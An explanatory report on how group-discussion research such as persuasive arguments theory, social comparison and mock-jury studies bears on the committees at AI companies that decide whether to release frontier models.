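# How the arguments a committee hears shape its decisions to release frontier AI models

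## How discussion shifts a group, and who decides on AI releases

Companies that build the most capable AI systems must decide whether to release each new one, to whom, and with what safeguards. A few people usually discuss the decision before anyone approves it. Some have read the safety tests closely, while others know the product or what a rival already sells. They learn things from one another, and some may change their minds.

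Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied how discussion shifts a group's views. Their best-known finding is that when members lean one way before a discussion, they tend to lean further that way after it, rather than settling at the average of their initial views. *Persuasive arguments theory* attributes this shift to the number, direction, force and novelty of the arguments people hear. If the theory is right, a committee's decision to release an AI model depends partly on what each member knew before the meeting.

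In this report, a *release committee* is any small group inside or above an AI company that recommends, approves or can delay the release of a model. Companies have their own names for these groups, and some barely qualify as committees.

### What the committee weighs

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Releasing one became more serious in 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an independent nonprofit, grades AI companies twice a year, reports that Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human guidance, and that it found thousands of them across virtually every major operating system and browser. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security.

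Much of what a committee knows about a model comes from tests, and some of it comes from a *red team*, people or programs assigned to make the model fail or cause harm so that the company finds the weakness before anyone else does. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes red teaming as unstructured adversarial testing meant to find risks that standard evaluations might miss, and reports that a single team ran over 350 exercises in 2025.

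A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set by a company in advance, at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve companies' published policies and quotes the wording of such thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. One way to reach "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. Astra was the first model to reach Critical, a classification OpenAI gave it for its cybersecurity abilities in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

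When a model crosses a threshold, somebody still has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for release, and that judgement depends on arguments. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says its reviewers may consider how well the safeguards hold up under attack, how many people will get access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. The reviewers may also look at what other companies already offer, because if a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker protections, one more release adds little risk. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

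A group's *argument pool* is all the arguments for and against a choice that its members could bring to the discussion. An argument is *shared* if every member knows it before the meeting, and *unshared* if only one or some do. Suppose everyone on a committee knows that a rival sells a comparable model, but only the head of the red team knows that a certain trick gets past a filter. The point about the rival is shared, and the point about the filter is unshared. An argument is *novel* to a member who had not considered it before hearing it in the discussion, so the point about the filter is novel to everyone except the head of the red team.

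Red-team findings are a likely source of novel arguments, since a red team looks for what nobody expected. They can count against release if an attack succeeds, or in favour of it if a long attempt to break the safeguards fails.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

The research began with James Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stoner asked participants, first alone and then in groups of five, to advise fictional characters who faced a risky choice. He asked each group to reach a consensus. The groups encouraged riskier behaviour than their members had encouraged alone (Gould and Walker, 2019, *Group Polarization*). This was a surprise, because earlier work had suggested that groups come out near the average of their members' opinions, and it became known as the "risky shift".

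The first explanations were specific to risk. In 1964, Wallach, Kogan and Bem proposed that people take bigger risks when they believe that all members share the responsibility. Collins and Guetzkow thought, also in 1964, that people who thrive on risk are unusually confident and so persuade the others. Bateson suggested in 1966 that people become comfortable with a risk by going over it repeatedly. All three explanations would be easy to believe about a company about to launch a product, but they can only explain shifts toward risk. Researchers soon found that when a group's members leaned toward caution on average, discussion made them even more cautious.

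The effect therefore has a more general name, *group polarization*, which means that after discussion, members move further in the direction they already leaned on average. The term does not mean here that a group splits into two camps, although that can also happen. A related quantity, the *choice shift*, is the difference between a group's decision and the average of its members' positions before discussion. Polarization concerns members' individual views after discussion, whereas the choice shift concerns the group's decision, which is how a release committee affects the public.

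Discussion does not always polarize a group. Gould and Walker report that polarization is more likely when the subject involves people personally, and less likely when members feel they have little in common. If a group has two equally strong and committed sides, they can move closer together. Colleagues at one company, discussing a model that some of them spent a year building, seem to meet the conditions for polarization fairly well, but this is an inference from the general findings, and no experiment has studied such people.

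Persuasive arguments theory offers one explanation for why discussion shifts a group, which *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti, 2016) sets out to formalize. According to the theory, people become more convinced of a view when they hear new and persuasive arguments for it. A group that leans one way will usually know more arguments on that side, so most of the arguments its members can share will support it.

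The rival answer is *social comparison*, in which people shift when they learn where others stand because they want to be seen in a good light. Gould and Walker distinguish two versions. In the first, people at first soften what they say because they misjudge what the others think, then speak more frankly once they find that others agree with them. In the second, one-upmanship, a member who sees that the group mildly favours something takes a slightly stronger position in the same direction, to stand out in a way the group will admire.

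Experimenters in the 1970s tried to separate the two explanations by controlling which arguments people heard. Proietti interprets the results as favouring persuasive arguments, while Gould and Walker note that people sometimes shift after learning only the others' opinions. Both mechanisms could operate in the same group, and neither has much to do with rank. But the sociologist Noah Friedkin argued in 1999 that much of the choice shift comes from some members having more influence than others, which matters if the chief executive is on the committee.

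### The theory as a sum

In its simplest form persuasive arguments theory is bookkeeping. Give every argument $a$ a weight $w_a$. Let $F_i$ be the arguments for release that member $i$ knows, and $C_i$ the arguments against. Before the discussion the member stands at

$$x_i = \sum_{a \in F_i} w_a - \sum_{a \in C_i} w_a$$

A member with a positive number leans toward release, and one with a negative number leans against it. Psychologists have long treated attitudes this way, as weighted combinations of arguments for and against. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, describe how Mäs and Flache based a 2013 computer model of polarization on this idea.

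Discussion then adds whatever was unknown to that member. Suppose that everybody says everything they know, so that each person leaves with the whole pool. (Proietti models an exchange of arguments in the same way, as the union of what the participants knew.) Write $F$ and $C$ for all the arguments for and against that at least one member knew. The member then moves by

$$\Delta x_i = \sum_{a \in F \setminus F_i} w_a - \sum_{a \in C \setminus C_i} w_a$$

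or, in words, by the weight of the novel arguments for release minus the weight of the novel arguments against.

It follows that if $k$ of the $n$ members already knew an argument, airing it moves the group's average position by $w_a(1 - k/n)$, toward release or away from it. When everyone knew the argument, $k = n$ and the average doesn't move, however strong the argument is, because it already helped set the group's starting position. In a committee of five where every argument has weight 1, airing one hazard that only a single member knew about shifts the average by 0.8, while airing ten hazards that everyone knew about doesn't shift it.

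Two examples show what the arithmetic can do. Every argument in them has a weight of 1.

In a three-member committee that leans toward release, each member knows two arguments for release that the others don't, and all three know the same argument against. Each member's score is the number of arguments they know for release minus the number against, so each starts at 2 − 1 = +1, a mild preference for release. When they talk, each hears four new arguments for release and no new ones against, and ends at 6 − 1 = +5.

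This is group polarization, and the choice shift is +4 if the committee acts on its members' new position. Each member reasoned sensibly, taking into account four considerations they had not thought of before. But the committee can only weigh arguments that at least one member knows. If there were five more objections that no member had thought of, a full count would be six arguments for and six against, yet the committee would still end at +5.

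**A committee that leans against release.** All five members know the same four arguments against release. There are also four arguments for it, but each member knows only one of them (two members know the same one). Each member therefore starts at 1 − 4 = −3, a fairly firm no. In the discussion, each member hears the three arguments for release they were missing but no new objections, so everyone moves from −3 to 4 − 4 = 0.

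This committee has moved three points toward release, although the full pool of arguments is balanced and no member leaned that way at the start. Strictly speaking, this is not group polarization, because the members moved against their initial lean. The theory still covers it because the direction of movement depends on the unshared arguments, which here all favoured release. In most groups, though not necessarily all, the unshared arguments favour the side the group already leans toward, so discussion usually exaggerates that lean.

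The two explanations also make different predictions in the second example. A member who cares about looking good to the others learns that they are all at −3 too. This gives the member a reason to stay there, or to move to −4 to look especially careful, but not to drift to 0.

The arithmetic does not inherently favour release. If the labels are swapped, so that everyone knows the four reasons to ship and the objections are scattered, the committee falls from +3 to 0. Real committees could plausibly be of either kind. Everyone on a committee might know the case for launching, while each specialist has noticed a different hazard. Or everyone might already know the hazards from years of public debate, while the specialists add new information about safeguards and demand.

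The second committee arguably ends up better informed than it began, so a shift toward release isn't always a failure of caution. Its members started at −3 because each of them was missing most of one side of the case, and the discussion filled in the rest. The first committee's members also learned something true, but once the five missing objections are counted, they moved away from the right answer as they grew more confident. Someone who saw only the two shifts, +4 and +3, could not tell which committee had gone wrong.

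The formula leaves out a lot. People keep things to themselves in meetings, and they disagree about how much an argument weighs. They may also lose track of arguments. Banisch and Olbrich explain that in Mäs and Flache's model, people can handle only a subset of the arguments at once, and the ones they discussed recently play a larger part.

Arguments can also attack or support one another, which adding them up doesn't capture, so Proietti models them as a network. In one example, two people who each know a different objection to a proposal talk, and both come away with two objections. If a third person who knows a point in its favour joins them, the result is closer to a tie. This is the usual argument for mixed committees. But Proietti then lets each person look harder at whatever contradicts their starting view. The first objector finds a flaw in the favourable point, and the supporter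 finds an answer to the two objections. They have now heard exactly the same things, yet they disagree more firmly than before. The example is constructed and not based on measurements, but it suggests that sharing every argument may not be enough to bring people together.

### Who decides

"Release" covers more than one decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, where the company keeps a model in an isolated environment, from deployment to its own staff and deployment to the outside world. A committee might meet before any of these steps. Four companies have named the bodies below to judge whether a model may be released.

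At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Leadership can override the group, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove that power. The arrangement may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework behind it.

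The Anthropic policy that METR quoted in December 2025 left release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic has since replaced that version. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave Anthropic the highest mark for having such an officer, but could not establish whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who made them.

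Of the four companies, Google DeepMind is the one where it is least clear who decides. According to Google, a forum called Launch Review approves its model releases, and a separate council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, the parent company, offers recommendations on longer-term questions about advanced AI. Under Google DeepMind's framework, published two months later, an external release must wait until "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not name this function, which may be Launch Review. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions reviews and "escalation procedures" but does not assign them to anyone. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body, if any, could stop a deployment independently of the company's executives.

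Microsoft states more clearly that executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. According to the text that METR reproduces, they receive the test documentation and a recommendation for deployment. The recommendation has to argue that the model's risk has been reduced to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The officers also have to check that the staff who wrote it made a good-faith effort to find out what the model can do. This format puts a case for deployment into the officers' argument pool, while objections come from the test documentation or the officers' own questions. Nobody outside the company can say whether this tilts their decisions.

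In several of these arrangements, some people discuss the evidence and others make the decision. Cohere, a smaller developer, takes this separation furthest, since its chief executive has delegated final authority to one person, the chief scientist. A theory of group discussion then applies to the advisers. Discussion shifts their views before they make a recommendation, and the decider hears only the arguments included in it.

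The written rules describe the criteria for a decision better than they describe the group that applies them. Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies at least half marks for their protocols on when a model may proceed. On whether a company had a dedicated management committee for risk, the median score was zero, and only G42, a company in Abu Dhabi with a four-member governance board, scored well. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a company's documented commitments may not match its practice. The companies also keep the proceedings of these bodies confidential. An outsider can often learn what a committee was supposed to consider, and sometimes the reasons the company gave afterwards, but not which arguments came up or how many members had already heard them.

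## Experiments that varied the balance of arguments

In an ordinary discussion, a colleague who explains why a plan is dangerous also reveals their opinion of it, so a listener who then changes their mind might be responding to the argument or to the opinion. To test persuasive arguments theory, experimenters had to find ways to present one without the other.

Most of these experiments used *choice dilemmas*, the kind of task Stoner had used. A textbook chapter hosted by the Institute for American Values includes one about Helen, a writer who is considering writing a novel. Participants mark the lowest chance of success at which Helen should go ahead, from 1 in 10 up to certainty. They answer alone, discuss the dilemma, and answer again.

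### Arguments without opinions

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, who did most to develop the theory, ran such a test in 1973. Each group discussed its dilemmas knowing that any speaker might be arguing against their own choice, so nobody could infer anyone's real position. In some groups the members defended their own choices, and their answers shifted in the usual way. In others they had to argue against their own choices, and the shift largely disappeared, probably because people know better arguments for what they chose than for what they rejected. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) count this experiment and a 1974 follow-up among several in which people heard new arguments without learning the others' attitudes.

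The 1974 follow-up was about *partially shared* arguments, which some members know and others don't. A short calculation shows why these should matter most. Suppose that each of $n$ members independently has probability $p$ of knowing an argument of weight $w$. If nobody knows it, nobody can raise it. If somebody does, everyone who didn't know it moves by $w$. The group's average position should then move by

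$$w\left[(1-p) - (1-p)^n\right]$$

The first term is the expected share of members who don't know the argument, and the second removes the cases in which nobody knows it. The result is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. In a group of five, it peaks when each member has about a one in three chance of knowing the argument, and the average then moves by a little over half of $w$. If the chance is only 1 in 20, the expected movement falls to 0.18$w$, because the argument usually doesn't come up. If the chance is 9 in 10, the expected movement is 0.10$w$, because almost everyone has already taken the argument into account.

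Also in 1974, Ebbesen and Bowers varied the proportion of risky to cautious arguments in a discussion. The higher the proportion of risky ones, the further people's choices moved toward risk. Controlling the balance matters because in a natural discussion a group's initial lean affects both what its members say and what they choose, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence that the arguments caused the shift. Bishop and Myers found such a correlation the same year. According to Brauer and colleagues, the number and direction of the arguments predicted the size of a group's average shift well.

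None of this isolates the effect of novelty, because a long list of arguments for taking risks might persuade even people who already knew every item on it. In *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) collected arguments that people had produced about choice dilemmas and sorted them by novelty and by validity, meaning how acceptable people found them. In the first of two studies, people judged valid, novel arguments more persuasive than arguments that were valid but obvious, or novel but not valid. In the second, people read samples of valid arguments, and their attitudes shifted toward the position that the novel ones supported.

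The readers in that second study had no group to impress, so social comparison is an unlikely explanation. The result also suggests that novelty has limits, since people are less persuaded by a surprising argument if they don't believe it. A red team that reports an unusual attack on a model may have to show that it works before a committee gives it much weight, though Vinokur and Burnstein didn't test anything like this.

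### Groups split into two camps

When most members lean the same way, persuasive arguments theory and social comparison both predict polarization. Their predictions differ for an evenly divided group. Suppose three members know the same three arguments for a plan, and three others know the same three arguments against it. If each argument counts as one point, the first camp starts at +3 and the second at −3. Persuasive arguments theory predicts that all six members will end at zero once they have shared all their arguments. Social comparison predicts that the camps will move further apart, because members mainly want to look good to their own side.

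Vinokur and Burnstein created groups split into opposing camps in two experiments with 455 undergraduates, reported in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*. The camps moved toward each other by a very large amount. The overall average also shifted, which is the usual polarization, but by much less.

The camps converged less on popular topics, which fits persuasive arguments theory because people who have often discussed a topic have already heard the other side's case. Some of the convergence could be conformity, since a person facing three opponents might move toward the middle just to end the argument, but conformity alone doesn't obviously explain the difference between topics.

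The experiment suggests that discussion would exaggerate members' views more in a release committee that mildly agrees from the start than in one that is openly split, for example between safety staff and product staff.

### Adding or averaging

In the simplest model of how a listener combines arguments, the listener adds up their weights, while in another the listener averages them. Two arguments with a weight of 6 each add up to 12 and six of them add up to 36, but the average is 6 in both cases, so under plain averaging the four extra arguments have no effect.

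In *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984), Hinsz and Davis found that the number of arguments matters as well as their force. A plain average of the arguments' force cannot explain this, but an average that also includes the listener's starting opinion can. Under that model, someone who starts at 2 ends at about 4.7 after hearing two arguments of force 6, and at about 5.4 after hearing six. Each additional argument adds less than the one before.

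Whether members add or average the force of arguments would matter to anyone preparing a case for a committee. Suppose a red team has one finding of force 10 and four minor ones of force 2 each. Including the minor findings raises the total from 10 to 18 but lowers the average from 10 to 3.6. The result from Hinsz and Davis counts against the simplest form of averaging, but it doesn't establish that padding a report with trivial findings is harmless.

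### The case for social comparison

Sanders and Baron objected in 1977 that Burnstein and Vinokur had dismissed social comparison too quickly. They thought both processes contributed, "with persuasive arguments facilitating the shifts motivated by social comparison". On this view, people already want to move in the admired direction and use the arguments to justify doing so.

Brauer and colleagues cite experiments by Baron and Roper in 1976 and by Myers in 1978 in which participants learned only the average or the spread of other people's answers. Their attitudes still polarized, even though they discussed nothing.

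Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that social comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for polarization. They drew on their 1975 study to explain why people shifted in experiments without discussion. People who learn that others have chosen differently can ask why, and may think of the others' reasons themselves. In the study, participants were told how others had answered a dilemma, then had time to think about either that dilemma or a different one. Only those who could think about the same dilemma shifted. This suggests that learning other people's opinions changes people's choices by prompting them to generate arguments, although the distraction may also have weakened any wish to fit in.

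They also tried to explain the evidence for social comparison in terms of arguments. People typically rate their own choice as more extreme than the choice they expect from others, and they admire choices more extreme than their own, which looks like a wish to outdo others. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* reports two experiments on this with 122 female undergraduates. In the first, participants gave more extreme answers for themselves than for others because they were surer of their own. The second suggested that people admire an extreme choice because it implies that the person making it has good reasons. If so, the admiration depends on arguments, or at least on the assumption that the person has them.

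This reply makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any shift can be attributed to arguments if unspoken, self-generated ones count. The experiments in which the two theories made opposite predictions in advance, such as the one with divided groups, are better evidence than reinterpretations of shifts after the fact.

Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis covered 33 independent effects from 21 articles. Tests of persuasive arguments gave an average correlation of about 0.75, and tests of social comparison about 0.44. Isenberg concluded that the two processes occur together and that arguments usually have the larger effect. Both correlations are large for social psychology, which is perhaps a reason to be suspicious of them. Witte and Ponocny (2024), in *Meta-analysis*, note that the studies behind large average effects in psychology tend to vary widely, so 0.75 is a poor guide to what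 any particular group will do.

The cause of the choice shift is still disputed. Witte and Ponocny themselves attribute it to normative pressure in the situation. They discuss a recent meta-analysis in which teenagers took slightly more risks when their peers were watching. The effect was much larger when the peers expressed a preference for risk, which they can do without giving reasons.

### Repetition and unequal influence

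Both explanations concern what people hear, but Brauer and colleagues asked whether members become more extreme because they repeat their own views.

They tested this with 35 groups of four students. The members of each group broadly agreed on five political issues, such as a national health care system or cuts to the military budget. Each student then had 15 one-minute, one-on-one meetings with other members, giving an opinion for 30 seconds and listening for 30 seconds. A fixed schedule determined who talked about what. One student might state a view on an issue six times and hear about it twice, while another might never mention it and hear about it three times.

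Discussion made attitudes more extreme. On a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answers are 14 points from the middle, attitudes on discussed issues ended an average of 5.81 points from the middle, compared with 4.84 on undiscussed issues, after adjusting for people's initial attitudes. Each time someone stated their own view, their attitude moved about 0.09 points further from the middle, or roughly half a point for six statements. Hearing someone else's view one more time added 0.05 points, which could have been chance. Hearing from one additional person added 0.21 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

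In the simple sum, repeating an argument that everyone already knows has no effect. This experiment is evidence against that. A product manager who makes the same case for a launch in six meetings, or a safety researcher who makes the same case against it, might become more confident without learning anything.

Persuasive arguments theory can explain one part of the result, that the number of speakers seemed to matter more than the number of statements, because three people are likely to have more distinct arguments than one person speaking three times. But Brauer and colleagues point out that social comparison fits this finding equally well.

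They also transcribed statements from 16 groups. Repetition had more effect in groups whose members reused one another's arguments, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation was still 0.54 after they controlled for the quality of the arguments, so the link wasn't simply due to good arguments being repeated more. In a second study, they told some groups to reuse each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so, and repetition again had more effect in the groups that reused them. Hearing a colleague repeat your point apparently strengthens your belief in it.

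Unequal influence, to which Friedkin, in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, attributes choice shifts, needs neither new arguments nor a wish to impress. If $x_i$ is the position of member $i$ before discussion and $c_i$ is that member's share of influence over the outcome, with the shares adding up to 1, the shift is

$$\sum_i \left(c_i - \frac{1}{n}\right)x_i$$

If everyone has equal influence, the group ends at its average. For a committee of five with members at +4, +1, +1, 0 and −1, that average is +1. If the member at +4 is the chief executive, with 40% of the influence, and the others have 15% each, the committee ends at +1.75 without anyone having learned a new fact.

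Unequal influence can't move a group beyond its most extreme starting position, because it only changes the weights in an average of those positions. Persuasive arguments theory allows such a shift, which helps to distinguish the two accounts. If five people all start at +1 and end at +5, new arguments can explain the change but unequal influence can't.

A group can also look more extreme for purely statistical reasons. In *Group-Induced Extremization*, Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude describe a group whose members start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of +1.5. After discussion the dissenter moves to 0 and nobody else changes. The average rises to +2, making the group more extreme, even though the only person who moved became more moderate. In their early review of ten studies, Lamm and colleagues thought this accounted for much of the polarization in the literature, because most of the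 groups probably contained a majority and a minority.

Arguments still play a role in their explanation. A majority usually voices more of them, which gives the minority an informational reason to move, on top of any social pressure. They also found one experiment in which individual members became more extreme, but most or all of those members had started on the same side. If a committee's vote goes from four-to-one to unanimous, the fifth member may have learned something or given in, but the change isn't evidence that the other four grew more confident.

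### Discounting the other side

People give an argument more or less weight depending on which side it favours, contrary to the assumption behind the simple sum. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), participants spent longer scrutinizing arguments that went against their prior beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

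Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, measured how much biased processing changes the effect of exchanging arguments. In an online experiment, 1,078 people in Germany each read seven arguments for and seven against one way of generating electricity (coal, gas, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar or biomass). They rated how persuasive each argument was, and gave their attitude to the technology before and after reading. They tended to find the arguments on their own side more persuasive.

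A balanced set of arguments moderates people's views by exposing them to points they had missed, most of which will be on the other side. But if they filter out the arguments they dislike, the rest reinforce their original view.

The earlier arithmetic can show when reading both sides makes someone more extreme instead of more moderate. Someone who knows four of seven arguments for coal power and two of seven against would start at +2. Reading all 14 would give them three new arguments for coal and five new ones against. If they accept all of these, they end at zero. If they accept 80% of the new favourable arguments and 60% of the new unfavourable ones, they gain 2.4 and lose 3.0, so they become slightly more moderate. At 90% and 50%, they gain 2.7 and lose 2.5, so they become more extreme. This happens whenever they accept new favourable arguments at more than five-thirds the rate of new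 unfavourable ones.

Banisch and Shamon's own model differs in detail but has the same kind of threshold. It fits the measured changes in attitude significantly better than a model in which people treat all arguments alike. They estimate that the bias was below the threshold for gas and biomass and above it for coal, wind and solar. The participants were volunteers from an online panel, so these estimates may not apply to Germans in general, let alone to engineers who have to defend a judgement in front of colleagues.

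Banisch and Shamon then simulated groups of people who process arguments with this bias. A weak bias made groups agree on one option faster, but a strong bias split them into two opposed camps, and the split lasted exponentially longer as the bias grew. These results fit persuasive arguments theory if it is amended so that an argument's weight depends on who hears it.

It can be rational to discount an unwelcome argument. If a stranger claims that the Earth is flat, the sensible conclusion is mainly that the stranger is unreliable. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated populations of agents that care only about accuracy and trust a source less when it makes claims they find unlikely. Many populations ended up with members fully convinced of opposite answers, and this happened more often when the agents communicated. Yet on average these agents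 were about as accurate as agents that gave every source the same fixed level of trust.

It is also easy to overstate how often people become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. In the best-known experiment, by Lord and colleagues in 1979, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two conflicting studies, and both groups reported becoming surer of their position. But the experimenters asked participants how they thought their attitudes had changed instead of measuring the change. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reviews later work that did measure it and found that people had not polarized and had, if anything, become more moderate.

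### Who talks to whom first

Even without any bias, the order of conversations can matter. In *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, Mäs and Flache (2013) built the model of argument exchange discussed earlier to explain how a population can divide into hostile camps even though nobody wants to differ from anyone else. They attribute the division to *homophily*, the tendency to talk with similar people.

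Suppose four people each know three arguments about a release, and each person's position is the number of arguments they know for it minus the number against. Ann and Bill each know two arguments for the release that nobody else knows, and both know the same argument against it, so each starts at +1. Carol and Dev have the reverse, so each starts at −1. If all four talk together, they pool five arguments on each side and end at zero. If Ann talks only to Bill, and Carol only to Dev, the first pair ends at +3 and the second at −3. The gap between the pairs triples, even though every conversation is friendly and every argument is sound.

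Mäs and Flache tested the theory in a group-discussion experiment with 96 participants and concluded that exchanging arguments can drive camps apart even when nobody is trying to distance themselves from the other side. This qualifies the earlier result about divided groups, where the camps converged because they were talking to each other. At a company, safety staff and product staff may each discuss a model among themselves for weeks before any joint meeting. Whether that meeting undoes the divergence would depend on how much of its case each side presents.

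### When a new argument gets too much weight

If the members of a group want the same thing and have time to tell one another everything, they give a novel argument the weight it deserves. In economic models of communication, there are two situations in which groups can give it too much weight.

A conflict of interests can skew the arguments a listener hears. Suppose a product lead knows three arguments for release and two against, all equally weighty and new to the listener. Hearing all five would move the listener one unit toward release. If the product lead wants the release and mentions only the three favourable arguments, a listener who takes them at face value moves three units. A wary listener can correct for this. Work on disclosure by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981 showed that if the listener knows what kind of information the speaker holds, the listener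 will treat silence as bad news, so the speaker may as well reveal everything. This correction fails when the listener can't tell whether the speaker is hiding an objection or never found one. Microsoft's executive officers might face this difficulty when they read a recommendation for deployment.

The other situation is limited communication, which can mislead a group even when everyone is honest. For example, one strong argument for release with a weight of +2 and seven small objections with a weight of −0.5 each add up to −1.5, a mild case for waiting. If a speaker has time for only one point and picks the most important, the listener moves by +2, toward release. A committee with a crowded agenda could make this mistake in either direction, since one vivid red-team finding might also keep many small reassurances from being heard.

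### Recent tests and the groups they apply to

*Silent minority* (Prahl, Van Swol and Kolb, 2017) is the most direct recent challenge to the theory. Participants gave their opinion of Donald Trump and read nine pieces of information about him, three positive and six negative. They then joined an online chat with confederates (people working for the experimenters), most of whom held a negative opinion of him. In some chats the confederates discussed only information the participant had just read, and in others only information new to the participant.

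The theory predicts that people will shift their views more when the information is new to them. Prahl and colleagues found no sign that unshared arguments were more persuasive or contributed to polarization. Only people in the minority who heard the information they had already read became more extreme.

The prediction clearly failed, but this may not refute the theory. Most participants had surely heard a lot about Trump before the experiment, so another unflattering fact may have seemed new without raising any issue they hadn't already considered. They may also have doubted claims made by strangers in a chat, and Vinokur and Burnstein had expected novelty to matter only for arguments that people accept. Both are after-the-fact excuses, and a direct replication on a less familiar subject would be more useful than either.

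*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes simulated group discussions between artificial agents, some of which were instructed to agree more readily with arguments they had not heard before. The instruction changed the shift by 0.19 scale points, but this estimate is too uncertain to establish an effect. Only conformity pressure had an established effect, and it reduced the shift by 0.23 points. This is weak evidence about people, because an agent may not follow such an instruction in the way a person responds to a new argument. The lack of an established effect from the instruction could therefore be due to the simulation.

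Outside the laboratory, discussion sometimes changes minds without making groups more extreme. *When deliberation produces persuasion rather than polarization* (2019) applies a new statistical method to a large randomized experiment on deliberation in small groups. The method defines persuasion as a change in a person's underlying preference that comes from contact with other group members. It separates this change from measurement error, and separates movement on the topic itself from movement between left and right. As its title indicates, the paper found persuasion rather than polarization. This result is consistent with persuasive arguments theory, which predicts polarization only if the arguments new to members mostly favour the side they already prefer.

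On the other hand, according to Brauer and colleagues, more than 200 studies had found polarization by 1995 in groups whose members all initially leaned the same way. But the effect is hard to predict for a particular group. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) points out that, read strictly, both theories predict a shift whenever members are on the same side and either have different supporting information or share a norm that favours one extreme. Nearly every like-minded group meets one of those conditions. To get a sharper prediction from persuasive arguments theory, someone would have to list what each member knew beforehand.

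The influence of arguments also seems to depend on how clear the decision is. In a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, Hale varied how ambiguous the choice dilemmas were. In the first experiment, as ambiguity increased, participants' answers were influenced more by social comparison and less by arguments they had thought of themselves. In the second, which used real discussion, groups shifted only when ambiguity was low. Judging whether a new model's safeguards are adequate is very ambiguous, so a release committee may not respond to arguments as strongly as students did on the choice dilemmas.

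Most participants in these experiments were students. They had usually just met, and their answers had no consequences. A release committee's members know each other's positions from earlier meetings, which gives them more basis for social comparison, and they have careers and sometimes money at stake. They also read documents in advance. If they all read the same test report, they already share its findings when the discussion begins, so only arguments missing from the report can still move the group's average position.

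## Mock juries and betting groups: when one side is easier to argue

Colleagues who have read the same test report may bring different findings to a meeting because they remember different parts of it. Kaplan and Miller (1976), in *Juror Judgments and Discussion*, tested this with mock juries of six women who listened to a recording of the facts in a trial. In half of the juries, everyone heard the facts in the same order, while in the other half each juror heard them in a different order and so probably remembered different facts best. Discussion made jurors surer of guilt when the facts looked incriminating and surer of innocence when they didn't. Both shifts were larger in the juries with mixed orders. Discussing a report's findings can therefore change people's views even when everyone has already read it.

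Myers and Kaplan also found in 1976 that discussion pushed mock jurors further towards whichever verdict the evidence favoured. Each jury considered eight traffic cases, four in which the defendant seemed guilty and four in which the defendant seemed innocent. The jurors discussed two of each kind and decided the other four privately. Their judgements of guilt and recommended sentences became more extreme only in the cases they discussed.

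MacCoun (1984), in *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, describes a 1977 experiment in which Kaplan controlled the arguments that mock jurors received. Jurors read a transcript that made the defendant look either guilty or innocent, then exchanged notes. But the notes they received were fakes, in which Kaplan had made the ratio of arguments for conviction to arguments for acquittal either the same as in the juror's own notes or the opposite. Jurors who received notes with the same ratio as their own moved further in the direction they already leaned.

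A jury's lean can also come from the jurors' own attitudes. In 1978 Bray and Noble had six-person juries consider a murder trial, with each jury made up of people who had scored either high or low on a test of authoritarian attitudes. Before discussion, the high scorers recommended an average sentence of 56 years and the low scorers 38. After discussion, the high scorers' average rose to 68 years and the low scorers' fell to 29.

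Some juries tend to shift the same way whichever side they start on, so polling a committee's members before a discussion may not predict which way they will shift.

### Leniency in criminal cases, severity in civil ones

Mock juries in criminal cases usually convict less often than their members would individually. Evenly split juries are more likely to move toward acquittal than toward conviction. A faction that favours acquittal also wins over more opponents than an equally large faction that favours conviction. Group polarization can't explain the shift in evenly split juries, because they have no initial lean to exaggerate.

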